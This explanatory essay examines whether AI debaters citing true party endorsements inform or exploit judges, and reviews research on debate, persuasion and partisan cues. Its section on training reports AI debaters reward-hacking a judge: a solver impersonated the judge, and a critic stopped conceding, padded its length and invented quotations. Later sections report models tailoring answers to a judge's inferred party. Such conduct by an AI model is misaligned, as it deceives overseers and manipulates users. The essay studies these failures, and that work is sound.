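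In a polarised system, she could have predicted Party B's opposition from Party A's support. Suppose that, among bills Party A endorses, Party B opposes 90% of those that serve her values and 98% of the others. Party B's opposition then has a likelihood ratio of 0.92, and her confidence that the bill serves her values should fall from 73% to 71%. The opposition counts slightly against the bill because it rules out agreement between the parties, which is rare but more common for bills that serve her values. If she instead treats opposition from a party she dislikes as a second recommendation, as strong as Party A's, her confidence rises to 88%. This is a form of double counting, prompted by the opponent's own reply.

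This mistake comes partly from a lack of information, which debate can supply. The opponent could point out that Party B opposes nearly everything Party A supports, so she can learn almost nothing from its opposition. This pattern can be checked against the parties' records, and the opponent has a strong incentive to mention it.

Facts are less likely to help if the excess weight comes from loyalty. Suppose only Party A's leadership endorsed the bill, and a judge loyal to Party A gives that endorsement a likelihood ratio of 10 when its true ratio is 1.5. Her confidence in the bill rises from 50% to 91%. The opponent then reveals that the other four bodies refused to endorse it, and she gives each refusal its proper ratio of 0.67. Her confidence falls to 66%, so she still rules for the bill, although all five positions together justify only 23%. The opponent has fully corrected the selection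 error, but the remaining weighting error decides the debate.

The opponent would then have to argue that the judge trusts her party's leaders too much. That claim can be as true as the count of endorsements, but she can't look it up. It depends on the party's record, her own values and how well she knows them, and a partisan judge may take it as an insult. Milgrom and Roberts's argument relies on facts that a speaker can prove, and how much weight an endorsement deserves is rarely one of them.

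### What training to win adds

A system instructed to argue for a bill may cite an endorsement because people often do, but one trained through thousands of rewarded debates will cite an endorsement if doing so has helped it win. The best recent evidence on how such training changes debaters comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. Reward hacking means exploiting the judge's errors to earn a higher reward without doing the task better.

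Researchers trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems. The model played both a solver, which answered the problem, and a critic, which argued that the answer was wrong. A weaker model, which did not change during training, judged whether the answer was right. The more of the judge's votes the solver won, the larger its reward and the smaller the critic's. The problems had known answers, so the researchers could see when the judge was fooled, but they did not use those answers to set the rewards.

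Without a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, even as its reward kept rising. It had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did this about 90% of the time. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave a peak of 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but the stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

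These results are encouraging for debate and fit the argument that an opponent can expose misleading claims. But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct answers and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because conceding reduced its reward. With no length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, because the judge mistook length for a sign of quality. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer. They concluded that hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations, and adding a rebuttal by the solver made the judge more reliable.

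A length limit would do little to stop a debater from exploiting endorsements, since "Party A supports this bill" is only five words. Citing a real endorsement is also less risky than inventing a quotation, because the opponent can't show that the endorsement is false.

Training could teach a debater which endorsements to use on which judge. A fixed AI judge has the same leanings in every debate, so the debater can find them by trial and error. With human judges, it may have to work out which party each one favours, perhaps from the questions they ask. Suppose that mentioning Party A's support raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points with a judge who leans towards Party A and lowers it by 20 with one who leans towards Party B. If the debater thinks the judge is equally likely to lean either way, mentioning the endorsement gains it nothing on average. If a question makes it 75%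 confident that the judge leans towards Party A, the average gain is 10 points. Even without being trained to win, the models in Carro and colleagues' 2025 study tended to pick the side that suited the judge described to them.

The debater arguing against the hospital bill would likewise learn to mention Party A's support for it when the judge leans towards Party B. Each judge would therefore hear about the endorsement from whichever side it helped, and would move towards her own party's position.

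Choosing evidence to suit the listener need not harm her. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models companies and political campaigners who use personal data about their audience to choose what to reveal. It shows that senders and listeners can both benefit, though the effects depend on how much the senders compete and whether listeners are wary of them. A supporter of Party A learns something useful from Party A's position, and a debater that knows her leanings can save her time by mentioning it first. The debater does harm when it has learned to cite the endorsement because she overreacts to it.

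Training an opponent to correct that overreaction may be difficult. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict, whether the solver was right or wrong. The critic improved only slowly, even though in another test it learned to classify the answers accurately itself. The researchers suspect that the judge was hard to sway or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. Correcting a judge may be even harder when her error favours her party than when it concerns a maths problem.

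Earlier work on training is more hopeful. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to argue for assigned answers to reading questions and found that judges became more accurate. Those questions, like the maths problems, had right answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that debates about value judgments may go differently, because judges may find it much harder to tell a plausible or flattering argument from a sound one.

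Any bias the debaters exploit could also reach users, who get only the opening answer and never see the debate. In their blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney and accept that it may lie as long as the solver's answers become more accurate.

On a political question, the opening answer might be "The legislature should pass the hospital bill." If the judge favours Party A, and answers that match the party's positions keep winning, training will push the system towards those answers. It could then recommend Party A's side to users without mentioning any party. With the maths problems, the researchers could see accuracy fall while the reward went up. A developer training a system on the hospital bill would see the reward but have no accuracy figure to compare it with.

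## How have human and AI judges responded to political cues?

No published experiment appears to have had AI debaters cite party endorsements to a judge, so nobody knows how often a true endorsement would change the verdict on a case like the hospital bill. The evidence is indirect. Researchers have run AI debates in front of people with strong beliefs, observed how AI debaters behave when they know a judge's views, and asked AI models to rate policies and statements with different names attached. Others have measured which features of an AI system's messages change people's political opinions.

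### Human judges with strong beliefs

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 as their subject because people hold strong and opposing beliefs about it but experts have checked the facts. From a pool of 650 people, they recruited 34 judges with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Either group could misjudge the claims. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may still reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

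The table shows how often judges were right before and after each session, across 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy (last column) was about three times as large for mainstream judges because consultancy made them less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics could also be due to chance.

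When a consultant argued unopposed for a wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, only 49% of them still had the right answer at the end. Among judges who began highly confident in the right answer, 27% abandoned it after a consultancy, compared with 13% after a debate, where an opponent argued the other side.

Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers that judges had given with low confidence, but only 33% of those they had given with strong confidence. In their 2026 study of little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues also found that judges with less initial confidence gained more from debate, by about 4 points, although that difference could be chance. A committed supporter of Party A may be very confident about the hospital bill from the start, so debate might help least with the judge most likely to give Party A's endorsement too much weight.

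The COVID-19 claims had correct answers that the researchers could look up, unlike the question of whether the legislature should pass the hospital bill. Rahman and colleagues also did not vary whether a debater mentioned a party. They ran further debates on climate claims, but AI models judged them, so the results can't show how people with strong views on the climate would respond.

### Debaters that know the judge's outlook

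In a 2025 study by Carro and colleagues, AI models tended to pick the side that suited a judge who disagreed with them. To establish which side the models would otherwise have picked, the researchers put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models, repeated and reworded them, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently. One model had put duty ahead of retribution, for example, so it faced a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. When the researchers asked the same question without describing a judge, the models rarely switched sides.

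Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. It was told to stay objective and never played the person described. The experiment therefore shows that models try to suit a judge, but not that doing so helps them win. A debater assigned to argue for the hospital bill can't switch sides, but it can still choose whether to mention Party A.

Models can also react strongly to a listener's party. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) asked six models 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. That share fell to 14–43% when the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to 85–93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat. The share had less room to rise than to fall, which may partly explain why it moved less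 for the Democrat. A judge who let slip her party while questioning a debater could change much of what it told her.

Rahman and colleagues also used AI judges, giving each one the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges. These AI judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew this profile and 77.3% when they did not, so tailoring did no visible harm. Both debaters could tailor their arguments, but only one was arguing for the truth. Tailoring might do more harm on a question about values.

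Carro and colleagues' 2025 study also found that models won more often when they argued for the side they had favoured beforehand, which could distort a test of endorsements. If a model's default answers lean towards one party, it may argue more persuasively for that party's bills even without citing an endorsement. An experimenter would have to make each debater argue both sides to cancel this out, as Carro and colleagues did in some of their debates.

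The judge preferred the second speaker in every pairing of models but one. If that speaker cites the mayors' association in the final turn, its opponent can't reply that the rest of the party refused to support the bill.

### How AI models treat an endorser's name

AI debates may also have AI judges, as in Google DeepMind's training experiments. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, tested how four AI models rate a policy depending on who supports it, though the supporters were governments, not parties. He wrote two deliberately moderate policies, one for a shared digital customs platform to cut paperwork for small exporters and one for a shared platform for reporting cyber attacks. Each description ended with a sentence naming the United States, the European Union, China or Russia as a supporter. The models rated each policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 100 (strongly support).

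Each model rated each combination of policy and supporter ten times, giving only a number. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment but also asked for a short justification. The table shows the averages across both policies.

| Model | What it gave | US | EU | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Score only | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | Score and reasons | 82.2 | 82.5 | 70.2 | 65.7 |
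| Claude Sonnet | Score only | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | Score and reasons | 72.0 | 72.0 | 53.9 | 49.4 |
| Gemini | Score only | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| Gemini | Score and reasons | 85.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek | Score only | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek | Score and reasons | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini all scored identical policies much lower when China or Russia supported them. DeepSeek, the only non-Western model, scored them nearly the same for all four supporters until it had to give reasons. Its score for policies with Russian support then fell by 33 points.

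Chupilkin does not think every such gap is a fault. Whether governments trust each other can affect whether a shared platform works, so a supporter's name can be relevant evidence. He objects that a model may include a judgment about trust without being asked, and without showing how much that judgment affected its answer or separating it from the policy's merits.

His results for the separate policies suggest where the gap might be reasonable. Claude Sonnet scored the customs platform only 1 point lower with Russian support than with American support, but scored the cyber platform about 29 points lower. The larger drop looks like an inference about motives, since a hostile government could exploit shared reports of cyber attacks more easily than simpler export forms. Gemini scored the customs platform 48.5 points lower with Russian support, which is harder to defend because the policy leaves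 every country's tariff rules alone.

The scores measure support, but treating them as probabilities that the policy is good gives a rough idea of how much weight each model put on which government supported it. Read this way, replacing American support with Russian support divided the odds that the policy was good by about 1.4 for DeepSeek, 2 for Claude Sonnet, 2.4 for GPT-5 and 10 for Gemini. The right figure depends on what kinds of policies each government has supported in the past. If the models were all judging on behalf of the same people, at most one of the four could be right.

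Asking for reasons lowered Gemini's figure from 10 to about 5 and raised DeepSeek's from 1.4 to about 3, although the models had no new evidence about the policies or the governments. Writing out reasons may have made the models use knowledge that they had not used when they gave only a number, which would mean the first scores were faulty. But then Gemini would have left out knowledge in Russia's favour, and DeepSeek knowledge against it. A developer who asks an AI judge to explain its verdict, to check whether an endorsement swayed it, may get a different verdict.

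In their reasons, the models mostly treated the name as a sign of credibility or danger. DeepSeek wrote that "EU support adds credibility", while GPT-5 wrote that "Russia's backing may create geopolitical trust concerns". These comments are plausible, but they can't show what produced the scores, particularly since asking for them had changed some of the scores.

The experiment has other limits. Chupilkin did not test the policies without a named supporter, so we can't tell whether American support raised the scores or Russian support lowered them. He told the models they were taking part in a survey simulation and not giving their own opinion, so their scores may have been predictions of how a typical respondent would answer. He tested only two policies, both chosen to be uncontroversial, and cautions that the results may not hold for other prompts or model versions. He also did not show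 any model an opponent's argument that the name should matter less.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of cue with other ways of persuading an AI model. One model spent ten rounds trying to change another's answers to moral dilemmas and questions about safety, using an assigned technique. The techniques included supplying information and the "elite cue", an appeal to the support of high-status members of a group.

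Elite cues, or appeals to prominent supporters, changed 64% of GPT-5's stated positions, while information changed 73%. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 15% and 27%. Each changed 24% of GPT-OSS's positions, and only DeepSeek V3.1 responded more to elite cues, by 42% to 38%. So elite cues had no general advantage over information with these models. But none of the questions concerned party politics, and the persuaders had ten rounds to find good arguments, while a debater usually has about three.

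### Party labels and the meaning of a sentence

Party labels changed what Cohen's students assumed a welfare plan would be like, and an endorsement could also affect how a judge reads policy information. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with AI models that label political texts for researchers. They reused an experiment in which ten people had classified 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The original researchers had removed every party name from the statements and then added one at random, ranging from the Greens on the left to the Freedom Party on the far right.

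Those ten people rated statements more positively when they were labelled as coming from the Greens and more negatively when they were labelled as coming from the Freedom Party, but the labels of the two centrist parties made no difference. Four AI models responded to all four labels. On Vallejo Vera and Driggers's most cautious estimate, the Green label made a model 14 points more likely to call a statement positive, and the Freedom Party label made it 17 points more likely to call one negative. With a statistical model matching the one used for the people, the Green label's effect was 46 points for the AI models and 22 for the people. The labels clearly affected the AI models more than the people, but how much more is uncertain.

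Some of this is sensible, because knowing the speaker's party helps a reader guess what a vague statement means, such as the one promising "a modern and objective immigration policy". But the labels in the experiment were random, so they gave no information about who had really written the statements, though the models had no way of knowing that.

A judge who uses the party's name to interpret a vague provision may also count the endorsement twice. If the hospital bill requires "fair" prices, for instance, she may read that as stricter because Party A supports the bill, favor the bill for its strictness, and then favor it more because Party A supports it. The opponent could prevent this by quoting the bill's definition of "fair".

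All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may handle labels differently.

### AI judges that play a partisan

A developer might try to get around human bias by using an AI judge, or by giving several AI judges different political outlooks. Carro and colleagues (2026) gave some AI judges a true general belief about a technology and others a false one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate raised the first group's accuracy from 91% to 93% and lowered the second group's from 13% to 8%, so both groups moved further towards the belief they had been given. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate made the misinformed judges more accurate, but only from 4% to 20%.

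Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, told six small AI models to act as left-leaning or right-leaning social media users and rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to support tweets about the war in Ukraine. On ordinary tweets, the left-leaning personas averaged 3.36 and the right-leaning personas 3.43. On tweets containing slogans, insults, loaded language or appeals to fear, the left-leaning personas averaged 2.41 and the right-leaning personas 3.43. The two kinds of tweet also differed in content, so the rhetoric may not be the only cause of the wider gap. Still, models playing partisans can agree about plain statements but disagree about charged ones, which could make it hard to predict how they would respond to a party's name.

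These personas may also be poor copies of real partisans. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges given a person's background and beliefs reached the same verdict as that person in 66% of debates, compared with 68% for AI judges with no profile and 50% expected by chance. An experiment that used AI models in place of Party A and Party B supporters might therefore reveal little about how real supporters would react to endorsements.

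### What makes AI messages persuasive

Outside debate, there is far more evidence on how AI systems change people's political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. In the main experiments, AI models used one of eight strategies to try to move each person towards a set position. The average conversation lasted nine minutes.

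Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. They moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. "Party A supports this bill" is a checkable claim, so it would count the same as a fact about hospital prices. The count therefore can't show whether endorsements persuade people more or less than other facts do.

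Factual claims persuaded people even though many were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. A different model that was told to make things up made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. So a debater may lose little persuasiveness by making only true statements, including about endorsements.

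The study's results on tailoring are more reassuring. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models personal data about the people they were talking to, which in some versions included party affiliation. This made the models only 0.4 points more persuasive on average. If that holds in debate, knowing which party the judge supports would not make a debater much more persuasive overall. But the average covers many kinds of tailoring, and mentioning a party chosen to suit the listener could still have a larger effect.

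Robison's American participants raised their approval of a policy by about 8 points when they learned that their party supported it. British participants in another study changed their opinions by about 9 points on average after a conversation with an AI model. The comparison is rough because the studies used different issues and populations, but it suggests that a short endorsement could influence a judge who supports Party A nearly as much as several minutes of argument.

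*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from producing a large amount of information quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length.

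Debates impose such limits. For example, debaters in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study had 100 words per turn, which leaves room for only a few facts and their explanations but is plenty for a short endorsement.

Telling the judge that a debater is an AI system would probably not make her more careful. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read the same message in favour of a policy, labelled as the work of an expert AI model, labelled as the work of a human policy expert, or unlabelled. The AI label did not make the message less persuasive. The policies were new, so most participants probably had no firm opinion about them. We can infer little about party labels from this result, because a party's name gives a reader a good idea of whose interests a message serves, which an AI label does not.

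## When does citing a true endorsement inform the judge, and when does it exploit the judge?

The size of an endorsement's effect on a judge does not show whether the debater treated her fairly by citing it. There are at least four standards for deciding whether the citation informed or exploited her, and they sometimes lead to opposite conclusions about the same sentence.

### Four standards

By the accuracy standard, a citation informs the judge if it moves her towards the answer she would reach with full information, and exploits her if it moves her away. This standard can't sensibly apply to one bill at a time, and makes more sense as an average over many bills. Suppose, as before, that Party A backs 80 out of every 100 bills that serve the judge's values and 30 out of every 100 that do not. A judge who responds perfectly to an endorsement goes from 50% to 73% confidence that the bill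 serves her values. That moves her towards the truth on the 80 bills and away from it on the 30, even though the debater said the same thing and she reasoned the same way each time.

One way to score a judge's accuracy is to count each endorsed bill as 1 if it serves her values and 0 if it does not, subtract her confidence that it does, square the result and average over all 110 bills. Lower scores are better. A judge who ignores endorsements and stays at 50% scores 0.25, and one who moves to 73% scores 0.198. A loyal supporter who jumps to 91% scores 0.231, which is still better than if she had heard no endorsement. In general, a judge gains from an endorsement as long as she overshoots by less than the distance she should have moved. Here she should move 23 points, so she gains at any level below about 95%. By this standard, a judge can overreact a lot to strong evidence and still gain,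 but only a little to weak evidence.

The proportion standard is stricter. Under this standard, a citation informs the judge if she moves about as far as the evidence warrants, given how the debater came to choose it. Selection errors and weighting errors therefore both count as failures, and the judge who jumps to 91% has made a mistake. The standard is hard to apply because it requires knowing how far she should have moved.

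A judge can also move the right distance for a bad reason. In *What's Wrong With Partisan Deference?*, Elise Woodard imagines a boy, James, who believes everything his parents tell him because he wants them to love him. His parents happen to always be right, so his beliefs are all true but not rational. A supporter who moved to 73% purely out of loyalty would meet both the accuracy and the proportion standards but, like James, would not be rational.

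The reasoning standard concerns how an influence works. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed it as an account of manipulation in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), where he calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. The word "sufficiently" keeps the definition from covering a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice. It also makes manipulation a matter of degree, and how much reflection is enough depends on the question.

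Sunstein doesn't think an official manipulates people by truthfully telling them that most of their community behaves in a desirable way, because what others do or think can be part of careful deliberation. He does see mild manipulation in a warning that people's chance of dying of heart disease will triple unless they change some habit, when the risk would rise only from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The word "triple" alarms people who wouldn't be worried by the actual numbers. An endorsement is like the report about the community if the judge thinks about what her party's support implies, but like the heart disease warning if the party's name makes weak evidence seem strong.

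Sunstein rejects the philosopher Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation, which covers only influences that typically work against a person's interests. He points out that a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car she ends up enjoying. Similarly, a debater could manipulate a judge into the right verdict, and this would never count against the debater under the accuracy standard.

By the disclosure standard, a citation informs the judge if she would give it the same weight after learning why the debater chose it. Sunstein similarly describes a justified feeling of betrayal afterwards as a common mark of manipulation. In the earlier example with five party bodies, a judge who moved to 60% because the mayors endorsed the bill should drop to 52% when she learns that the debater searched all five for a supporter. An experimenter can apply this standard without knowing whether the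 bill is good.

But passing the test doesn't show that the judge gave the endorsement the right weight. Most of the evidence comes from research on nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice that steer them without removing any options. In *Nudgeability*, de Ridder, Kroese and van Gestel (2021) reviewed this research and found that nudges can work even when people are aware of them, although people's existing preferences limit how far nudges can move them. A supporter who wants to agree with Party A might hear why the debater mentioned it and not change her mind. According to *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, nudges rely on mechanisms that people do not consider meaningful to a decision. So a judge may be influenced by a party's name even if she denies that it is a good reason.

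Failing the test can also be misleading, because a judge who learns that a debater guessed her party may discard good evidence out of annoyance. In Robison's study, an accusation of lobbying similarly lowered participants' support for a tax change but barely altered the effects they expected the change to have.

### Can trusting one's party be a way of reasoning?

The reasoning standard is hard to apply because philosophers disagree about whether following a trusted source is reasoning or a way of avoiding it. Critics of nudges say nudges bypass people's capacity to deliberate. In *Nudges in a post-truth world* (2017), the philosopher Neil Levy replies that some nudges, which he calls nudges to reason, make people more responsive to genuine evidence.

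Levy's main example is the choice of who delivers a correction. He cites an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler on false beliefs about President Obama's policies. The correction worked on conservatives when it came from a conservative think tank through a conservative news channel. When both were liberal, conservatives' attitudes towards Obama became more negative. Levy argues that people can't check most of what others tell them, so they look for signs that a speaker is competent and means well, and a shared political outlook is one of these signs. On his account, choosing a source the audience trusts appeals to abilities that are part of reasoning.

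A debater who tells a supporter of Party A what Party A thinks is choosing a source much as in Levy's example. But the correction in that example is true, and the trusted source helps people accept what the evidence already shows. A debater would cite a trusted party just as readily to defend a bad bill. Geoff Keeling objected that nudges to reason do not respect people's autonomy. Levy replied in *Nudges to reason* (2017) that, at most, they may threaten it when used in certain ways and in certain circumstances. Their use by a system that developers reward for winning, whichever side it argues, seems to be one of those circumstances.

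*The (higher-order) evidential significance of attention and trust* (2023), a commentary on Levy's later book *Bad Beliefs*, notes that he treats social cues as higher-order evidence, which usually means evidence about how well someone has assessed other evidence. It asks how social cues can count as higher-order evidence, since Levy seems to use the term differently. The usual meaning would suit an endorsement, which gives the judge less information as she comes to understand the facts herself.

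Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* helps explain the worry that citing a true endorsement can exploit the judge. In his analysis, a nudge works by triggering a disposition to decide by a particular rule of thumb, and the concern is that this undermines the person's ability to reason well at that moment. In a debate, the words "Party A" might prompt the judge to side with her party when she would otherwise have asked what the bill does to prices.

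Regina Rini defends partisan trust more directly in *Fake News and Partisan Epistemology* (2017), arguing that letting party membership affect whose word one accepts is not always a fault. As Woodard reconstructs the argument, party membership broadly reflects a person's values, so it is a reasonable sign of whose judgment to trust on political and moral questions. On the hospital bill, the judge would supply the values and rely on Party A, which knows more about hospitals, to work out which bill fits them.

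Woodard accepts that this kind of trust would often be reasonable if people used it that way. She distinguishes it from a deeper deference, in which someone adopts a party's view because she thinks the party knows better what is worth caring about. She objects that much real partisan trust is closer to this deeper kind, because people often get their political values from their party. She cites work by Matthew Levendusky on people whose party no longer matched their position on an issue. In 53% of cases they changed their position to match the party's, and in 28% they changed party. These figures concern positions, so they are only indirect evidence about values, but Woodard also cites panel research by Paul Goren in which party identity influenced core political values and not the reverse.

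This is also a problem for the accuracy standard. If Party A taught the judge most of her values, its endorsements will nearly always match the verdict she would reach with full information, and the likelihood ratio will be very high. But she will learn little from them except what the party wants.

Woodard also cites experiments by Howard Lavine and colleagues on people whose values and party conflict. When partisans saw which party backed each policy, their probability of choosing the one closest to their own stated values fell by more than 0.3. This happened only among people firmly attached to their party, not among those with mixed feelings about it. So Rini's argument fits a judge who holds her values independently and can imagine her party getting a bill wrong. It fits a devoted supporter much less well, and she is also the judge most likely to be swayed by an endorsement. Woodard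 relies mostly on American research and warns against assuming that parties elsewhere work the same way.

### Could an endorsement replace the judge's own assessment?

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory of when one person should let another's decision replace her own. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, summarises its central claim, the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, the normal way to justify a person's authority over someone is to show that she would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her if she treated his directives as authoritative. Raz argued that a directive then pre-empts her own reasons, so she should let it replace them instead of weighing it alongside them. For example, a patient who trusts her pharmacist takes the dose he prescribes and doesn't average it with her own guess.

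Darwall objects that this is the wrong kind of reason for authority. Someone might be richer if she always obeyed a neighbour's instructions about money, but that would not entitle the neighbour to give her orders.

Party endorsements fit Raz's theory of authority badly, because a party that announces its support for a bill is not directing a debate judge to do anything. The theory might still apply to belief, as it does when someone accepts expert advice in place of her own opinion. The test would then be whether the judge would be right more often by adopting Party A's position than by relying on her own assessment.

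Suppose half of all bills serve the judge's values, Party A has its usual record, and the judge is equally good at recognising bills that serve her values and bills that don't. If her own reading is right less than about 73% of the time, she does best to follow Party A whenever they disagree. If it is right more than about 78% of the time, she should follow her own reading. Between those figures, she should support a bill only when she and the party both favour it. So a judge who can't assess bills well loses nothing by letting the party decide, as long as there is no other evidence.

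But a debate is meant to provide other evidence. Suppose the opponent makes three independent points against the bill, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.6. A judge who weighs them against Party A's endorsement should lower her confidence in the bill from 73% to 37% and rule against it. If she treats the endorsement as pre-emptive, so that it replaces the other evidence, she stays at 73% whatever the opponent proves, and there is no reason to hold the debate.

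An endorsement can therefore substitute for an assessment the judge has had no chance to make, but it should not replace one she is still making. Raz's idea is still a useful warning against counting an endorsement and the study it is based on as separate evidence.

### Six versions of the hospital bill

The accuracy and proportion standards depend on how the judge responds, so the table assumes a response in each case. In every case, she supports Party A and the party has its usual record. The judgments in the last two columns are less certain than the arithmetic.

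| Case | Evidence warrants | She moves | Accuracy | Proportion | Reasoning | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two minutes, no expertise | 50% → 73% | 50% → 73% | Informs | Informs | Informs | Informs |
| She has studied the full text | 40% → 42% | 40% → 64% | Exploits | Exploits | Unclear | Depends on her loyalty |
| Debater inferred her party | 50% → 73% | 50% → 91% | Informs | Exploits | Unclear | Informs, if she is loyal |
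| Endorsement of an earlier draft | 50% → 64% | 50% → 73% | Informs | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits |
| Party B's support cited to put her off | 73% → 93% | 73% → 50% | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits | Exploits, for most judges |
| Will the bill lower prices? | 50% → 55% | 50% → 73% | Exploits | Exploits | Probably exploits | Depends on her loyalty |

The judge has two minutes and no expertise, so she can't follow an argument about hospital pricing, and who backs the bill is probably the most useful thing she can learn in a sentence. If the debater told her that it cited Party A for this reason, she would have no cause to change her mind. This assumes she knows roughly what Party A stands for, which matters because novices who relied on endorsements did worse in Lau and Redlawsk's mock elections.

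The judge who has studied the full text is 40% confident that the bill serves her values. Party A's support adds little to what she has read, so its likelihood ratio is perhaps 1.1. If she instead uses 2.67, the ratio that would suit someone who knew nothing, her confidence rises to 64% and she reverses her verdict. Her new verdict is right 42% of the time, while her original one would have been right 58% of the time. The reasoning standard is hard to apply here because she has reflected far more than the judge with two minutes and the debater has given her an accurate fact, yet that fact has led her to abandon a better verdict that she reached after hours of reflection.

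A debater can infer the judge's party without exploiting her. Suppose she asks about rural hospitals, and the debater guesses that she supports Party A and mentions its position. The party has only one national leadership, so the debater could not pick a favorable endorser from several. The guess affected which party she heard about but not what that party had decided, so the evidence still warrants 73% confidence. If she moves to 73%, the citation meets every standard. Even if she supported Party B, the citation would inform her, since Party A's support should then lower her confidence.

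The loyal judge in the table jumps to 91%. This is 18 points too far, but she is still more accurate than if she had heard nothing, so the citation counts as informative under the accuracy standard. Disclosing that the debater mentioned Party A because the judge supports it would not change her mind, because she considers her own support for the party an excellent reason to listen.

In the fourth case, the debater truthfully says that Party A endorsed the bill in March but omits that a committee amended it in May. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the amendments left the parts the judge cares about alone and a 40% chance that they changed so much that the old endorsement carries no information. The likelihood ratio drops from 2.67 to 1.75, which warrants a probability of 64%. The judge moves to 73% because she thinks the endorsement covers the current text. On average she is still better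 off than if she had heard nothing, so the accuracy standard permits what most people would call a trick. The other standards forbid it, and she would surely feel betrayed if she learned of the amendments. If Party A had reviewed the final text and declined to back it, the warranted probability would be about 22%, and the citation would fail the accuracy standard too.

The opponent can also use a party's name to turn the judge against a bill. Suppose she knows that Party A backs the bill, and the debater arguing against it adds that Party B, which rarely supports such bills, backs it too. If Party B supports 10% of the bills Party A endorses that serve her values and 2% of those that do not, the likelihood ratio is 5, and her confidence that the bill serves her values should rise from 73% to 93%. If she counts Party B's approval against the bill, her confidence might instead fall to 50%,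 even though the endorsement is evidence in the bill's favor.

A judge could plausibly turn against a bill on learning that the opposing party supports it. Woodard cites experiments by Goren and colleagues in which hearing what the opposing party valued changed people's stated values more than hearing what their own party valued. For example, learning that Democrats favoured equality of opportunity lowered Republicans' support for it more than it raised Democrats' support. But *Consensus is a Cue for Quality* found that partisans took unexpected agreement from the other side as a good sign, so citing the opposing party's support against a bill could backfire. Citing it would be fair if that party usually supports bills of that kind and the judge usually dislikes them.

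When the question is whether the bill will lower prices, Party A's endorsement should move the judge's confidence by only 5 points, as in the earlier example. If she responds as she would to a question about her values, she overshoots by 18 points. Any confidence above 60% leaves her less accurate than if she had not heard the endorsement.

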